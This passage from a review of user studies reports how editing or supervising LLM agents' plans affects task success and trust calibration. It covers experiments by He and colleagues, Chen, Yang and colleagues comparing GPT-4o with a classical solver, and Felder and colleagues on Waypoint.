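The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Some could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Others could supervise its execution by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. One group could do both, and one could do neither. Three of the supplied plans were good and three had flaws. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct result:

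| Task | Supplied plan | No involvement | Edit plan | Supervise actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
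| **Average** | | **54%** | **47%** | **53%** | **56%** |

The averages did not differ significantly, but results on some individual tasks did. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. Splitting the step could fix this, but people who only supervised the actions could not add the missing action.

On the alarm task, editing significantly reduced success. It also lowered the average quality of all three good plans, from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Because each main step became exactly one action, an edit that looked harmless could remove a detail or action the agent needed. He and colleagues suggest showing a preview of the actions each step would produce, which might have prevented some of these mistakes.

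Supervising the agent's actions helped most on the trip task. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some participants caught this. Across the experiment, about a third of the high-quality plans still led to a wrong result, so checking only the plan would have missed those errors.

Editing did not make people's trust better calibrated. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group, the same rate someone would get by trusting all six supplied plans. Participants with no involvement nearly did this, trusting 87% of the good plans and 86% of the flawed ones. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

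People who edited plans also felt less confident in them and found the work more demanding. The participants had no private information about the tasks, such as a preference for a particular hotel, so the experiment can't show how much editing helps people who have such information.

### Trust in a solver and in GPT-4o

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had thirty people judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a conventional solver that was always correct, and the others came from GPT-4o, a language model. The researchers chose GPT-4o's plans so that half were correct.

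Each person judged two plans from each of four planners and rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 1.76 | Not significantly different from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with revision | 1.38 | 4.45 |

People trusted the solver much more, which was justified because it made no mistakes. Explanations seemed to help them judge GPT-4o's plans, and the difference was statistically significant. But those explanations told people whether the plan was correct before they accepted or rejected it, whereas with GPT-4o alone they found out only afterward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's own explanation, which may be wrong, would help someone spot a bad plan.

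In the revision version, people chose a step and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Compared with GPT-4o alone, they reported slightly more trust and judged slightly fewer plans correctly, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan, although the same model wrote the revision and could have repeated its mistakes.

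In the experiment by Felder and colleagues, participants rated their willingness to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes at 3.88 out of 5 with Waypoint and 3.38 with the ordinary mode. They did no better with Waypoint on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Their greater trust may have been justified, since agents followed more of their requests with Waypoint, but they gave their ratings before the agents had written any code.
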